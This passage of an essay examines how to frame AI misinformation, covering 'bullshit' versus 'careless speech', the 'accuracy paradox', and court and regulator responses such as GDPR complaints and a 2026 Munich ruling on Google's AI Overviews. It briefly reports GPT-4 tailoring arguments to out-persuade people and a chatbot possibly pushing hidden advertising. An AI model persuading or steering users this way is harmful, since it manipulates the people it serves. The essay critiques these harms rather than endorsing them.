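Frankfurt's idea seems to require a speaker with attitudes, which software may not have. Liang and colleagues describe a distinction between "hard" bullshit, which is meant to mislead the audience about the speaker's motives, and "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. A model with no intentions could produce the soft kind. DeVilling avoids the question of attitudes by placing the indifference in the training rewards. On this account, an assertion is bullshit when the impression it makes, rather than the evidence for it, determines whether it is made.

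Calling AI output bullshit is a good warning against trusting an answer because it sounds sincere, but it is less useful for comparing models. If every output is bullshit, the word applies equally to a model that is wrong 1% of the time and one that is wrong 60% of the time. Liang and colleagues' index does distinguish between models, but they treat AI systems as agents capable of bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense, which reopens the argument about whether these systems have minds.

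Saying that a model "bullshits" rather than "hallucinates" still describes the model's behaviour. It adds nothing about false sources, differences between readers or a company's decision to have the model answer more questions.

### "Careless speech"

Wachter and colleagues agree that "bullshit" describes a model that has only learned to predict text. They argue that the word fits finished products less well, because companies fine-tune their models and add constraints partly to make answers truthful. Their own term is "careless speech". They stress that a model can't be careful or careless, and that careless speech results from decisions by the companies that provide it.

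Under their definition, careless speech answers a request for facts in a form that an average user would reasonably take as true, but has at least one of these faults: it is false or incomplete, relies on a single viewpoint, gives no sign of uncertainty, lacks references, cites sources that don't support it, or summarises its sources wrongly. The definition therefore covers true but misleading answers, which the rule against negligent falsehoods leaves out.

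The harm to each person may be small, but Wachter and colleagues are more worried about how it slowly accumulates. A model tends to repeat the most common account of a subject, people publish its answers, and developers train later models on the published text. Minority views could become rarer even if no single answer did noticeable damage.

The definition is very broad, however. Taken literally, it seems to include the answer "Paris" to a question about the capital of France, if the chatbot gives no reference. Wachter and colleagues accept that people can reasonably disagree about whether an output qualifies, and that the long-term harms are hard to measure. A regulator could enforce parts of the definition, such as the rule about citations, but would struggle to show that public knowledge had improved.

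### The "accuracy paradox"

Li and colleagues argue that making models more accurate can create new harms, an effect they call the "accuracy paradox". People who see a model do well tend to assume each answer is reliable, so they check less. Regulators who focus on accuracy may overlook answers that are "not inaccurate" but steer people. If developers always favour the best-supported answer, public opinion may converge on subjects where disagreement is healthy.

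In one example, a user reported that ChatGPT recommended a nutrition programme during a conversation about sushi and supplied a working link. An OpenAI engineer attributed such reports to hallucination. If the recommendation had been an advertisement, every detail could have been correct, and an accuracy test would not have detected the problem.

The argument about regulators is the strongest, because a company that has to meet a single target will work on that target. The argument about trust needs more support, because less checking doesn't always cancel out the benefit of fewer errors.

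Li and colleagues also use the word "accuracy" loosely, connecting it at various points with matching known facts, predicting the next word and sounding fluent. A model can get more dates right without becoming more fluent or persuasive. In one study they cite, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it could tailor its arguments to the listener, but that is a reason to worry about personalised persuasion whether or not the model is accurate. They don't oppose making models more accurate, but they want regulators to consider trust, autonomy and diversity of views as well.

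### Errors that models and readers make together

Oliveira and colleagues propose asking which errors people fail to see, and why, instead of "How wrong are LLMs?" They describe error as "co-constructed", meaning that a plausible answer and a reader's shortcuts produce it together. Their experiment with three evaluators is too small to establish this as a general theory.

Shao attributes misinformation to a wider range of causes, using the idea of "distributed agency". On this view, an outcome comes from a network of people, data, programs and screens, and no part produces it alone. Shao compares the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. The training data, the way the model generates text and the checks on its output all have holes, and a falsehood reaches the reader when the holes line up.

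This account handles the case of the 50 patients in Wales well, because their false belief depended on both the answer and their circumstances. Its weakness is that almost every accident has several causes. A driver, a pothole and a worn tyre may all contribute to a crash, and the council can't decide from a list of them whether to mend the road.

### What courts and regulators have done

Whether misinformation is described as model behaviour has practical effects in law, because courts and regulators have to decide who is responsible. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. Li and colleagues describe a Norwegian man who asked ChatGPT what it knew about him and was falsely told that he had murdered his children. The campaign group noyb has challenged AI companies over such inaccuracies. The Swedish data protection authority treats the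 GDPR's accuracy principle as a tool against hallucinations, and recommends measures such as retrieval, confidence thresholds and human review.

"Accuracy" can mean two things here. The man's complaint is about whether the information on one person is right. Guidance for European regulators also refers to "statistical accuracy", which is how often a system gives correct outputs. A chatbot that was right about 99.9% of people would have high statistical accuracy, but if 10 million people asked about themselves, it would still give false information to 10,000 of them, and its high overall accuracy would not resolve their complaints.

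The principle also covers only personal data, so it may help someone whom a chatbot falsely calls a murderer, but not a patient who is told the wrong prescription charge.

When a chatbot makes a false statement that damages someone's reputation, defamation law raises the question of whose statement it is. In June 2026 a Munich court ruled that Google's AI Overviews are the company's own words and that Google is liable for false claims in them (Stanciuc, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, 2026). Google is contesting the ruling (MediaPost, *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims*, 2026), but if it stands, the same reasoning could apply to other companies' answer engines. There are still few rulings on such questions (Techdirt, *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*, 2026).

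The Munich ruling has a loose precedent in a case where Germany's Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions, the phrases that appear as someone types a search. Two years before the Munich ruling, Wachter and colleagues had discussed that case and thought it offered the most promising route to holding AI companies responsible for false answers.

If an answer is treated as the company's own words, no one has to decide what the model believed. This would probably also weaken the company's excuse that a source was wrong. A search engine that lists a false page points to someone else's claim, but a company that summarises the page in its own words repeats the claim.

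American courts can't always avoid the question of state of mind. A public figure who sues for defamation has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. In July 2026 Google failed to have a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck thrown out, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The decision doesn't establish that Google defamed anyone.

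*Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) calls Starbuck's theory of actual malice "sensational", and its subtitle refers to a chatbot that "allegedly rats out its maker". If the theory relies on what the chatbot wrote about Google, one objection is that a model can invent facts about its maker as easily as about anyone else. Records of complaints to Google and of what its staff did about them would be better evidence.

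Air Canada took the language of model behaviour literally when it suggested, in the case about bereavement fares, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

These rules do little to help people whom a chatbot misleads about a voting deadline or a medical study. Wachter and colleagues found that EU law contains few duties to tell the truth, and that most of them apply to particular sectors, professions and state institutions. They propose a new duty for AI companies to reduce careless speech. In a University of Oxford announcement (2024), Wachter says that current incentives favour limiting liability and maximising profit over making the technology more truthful. A duty limited to negligent falsehoods would be easier for courts to apply, but it would permit most answers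 that are true but misleading.

### What defenders of the framing can reply

Defenders of the behavioural framing can accept much of this criticism and widen their tests to measure what people believe after reading an answer. If 40% of people who read a chatbot's answer held a false belief, compared with 10% of those who read a full explanation, the answer would have a misleading effect of 30 percentage points. Testers could compare models by this figure, and developers could train models to reduce it.

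The main obstacle is the amount of reading required. Software can mark 1,000 answers in minutes, but showing each answer to 100 people would take 100,000 readings, plus another 100,000 for the full explanations. Developers would probably test a sample and train a program to predict reactions to the rest. That program could learn the average reaction and miss those of unusual readers, such as the 50 patients in Wales.

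Defenders can also say that the rival accounts are harder to measure. This is a good reason to keep counting false answers, though Liang and colleagues' index suggests that researchers can turn at least some rival ideas into tests. But a harm that is hard to measure can still be large. If companies publish figures only for the errors that are easiest to count, they have most reason to fix those errors.

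Each side accuses the other of letting developers escape blame. United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’* argues that the word makes a predictable failure sound like an almost human quirk of the machine. Its claim that the systems have no built-in way of saying "I don't know" is too strong, since some models often decline to answer. Defenders reply that if models, sources and readers all share the blame, a developer can always point to the others.

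The dispute is easier to settle if we separate causing an error from being responsible for preventing it. In the pharmacy example, the error would not have reached the last reader if the original chatbot had declined to answer, if the writer of the guide had called the pharmacy, or if the other chatbot had looked for a better source, so all three contributed. But it is reasonable to expect more from the companies, because they could change how their chatbots handle millions of similar questions, while the writer could correct only one guide.

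### Putting the fault in users' behaviour

Another framing holds users responsible for being misinformed because they ask vague questions, trust fluent answers and don't check them. The remedy is then media literacy, or teaching people how to judge information. Companies' notices often imply something similar. Wachter and colleagues reproduce one that tells people to double-check Gemini's responses. Google's help page recommends a feature for doing so, but warns that it can also make mistakes and that users should evaluate what it finds.

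This framing works best when the right answer depends on the reader. Only users know where their doctor and pharmacy are, and teaching them to include such details could prevent many wrong answers. Teaching them to ask what an answer leaves out could also help somewhat with misleading true statements, though someone who doesn't know that an exception exists may still not think to ask about it.

Literacy helps less when a chatbot's source is false, because a careful reader who searches the web may find the same false page. If no accurate page exists, even a highly skilled reader cannot find one.

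Scale is a bigger difficulty. With 2 billion answers a day and an error rate of 0.1%, spending one minute checking each answer would take about 33 million hours a day. Even if every check worked, people would spend nearly 17 hours for each error they found. It would make sense for them to check only the answers that matter most to them, so they would miss most errors. Users also can't influence a company's decision to answer questions it used to refuse, except by no longer using the product.

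Evidence about users' behaviour can depend on the chatbot they used, just as a count of model errors can depend on the users. If half of readers fail to notice a false answer, testers could record this as carelessness even when the company could have prevented many of the failures by making the answer plainer and adding a precise link. A fair test of media literacy would therefore give one group a lesson and the existing chatbot, and another group an improved chatbot without a lesson. Testers would use the same questions for both groups and count how many people in each ended up with a false belief.
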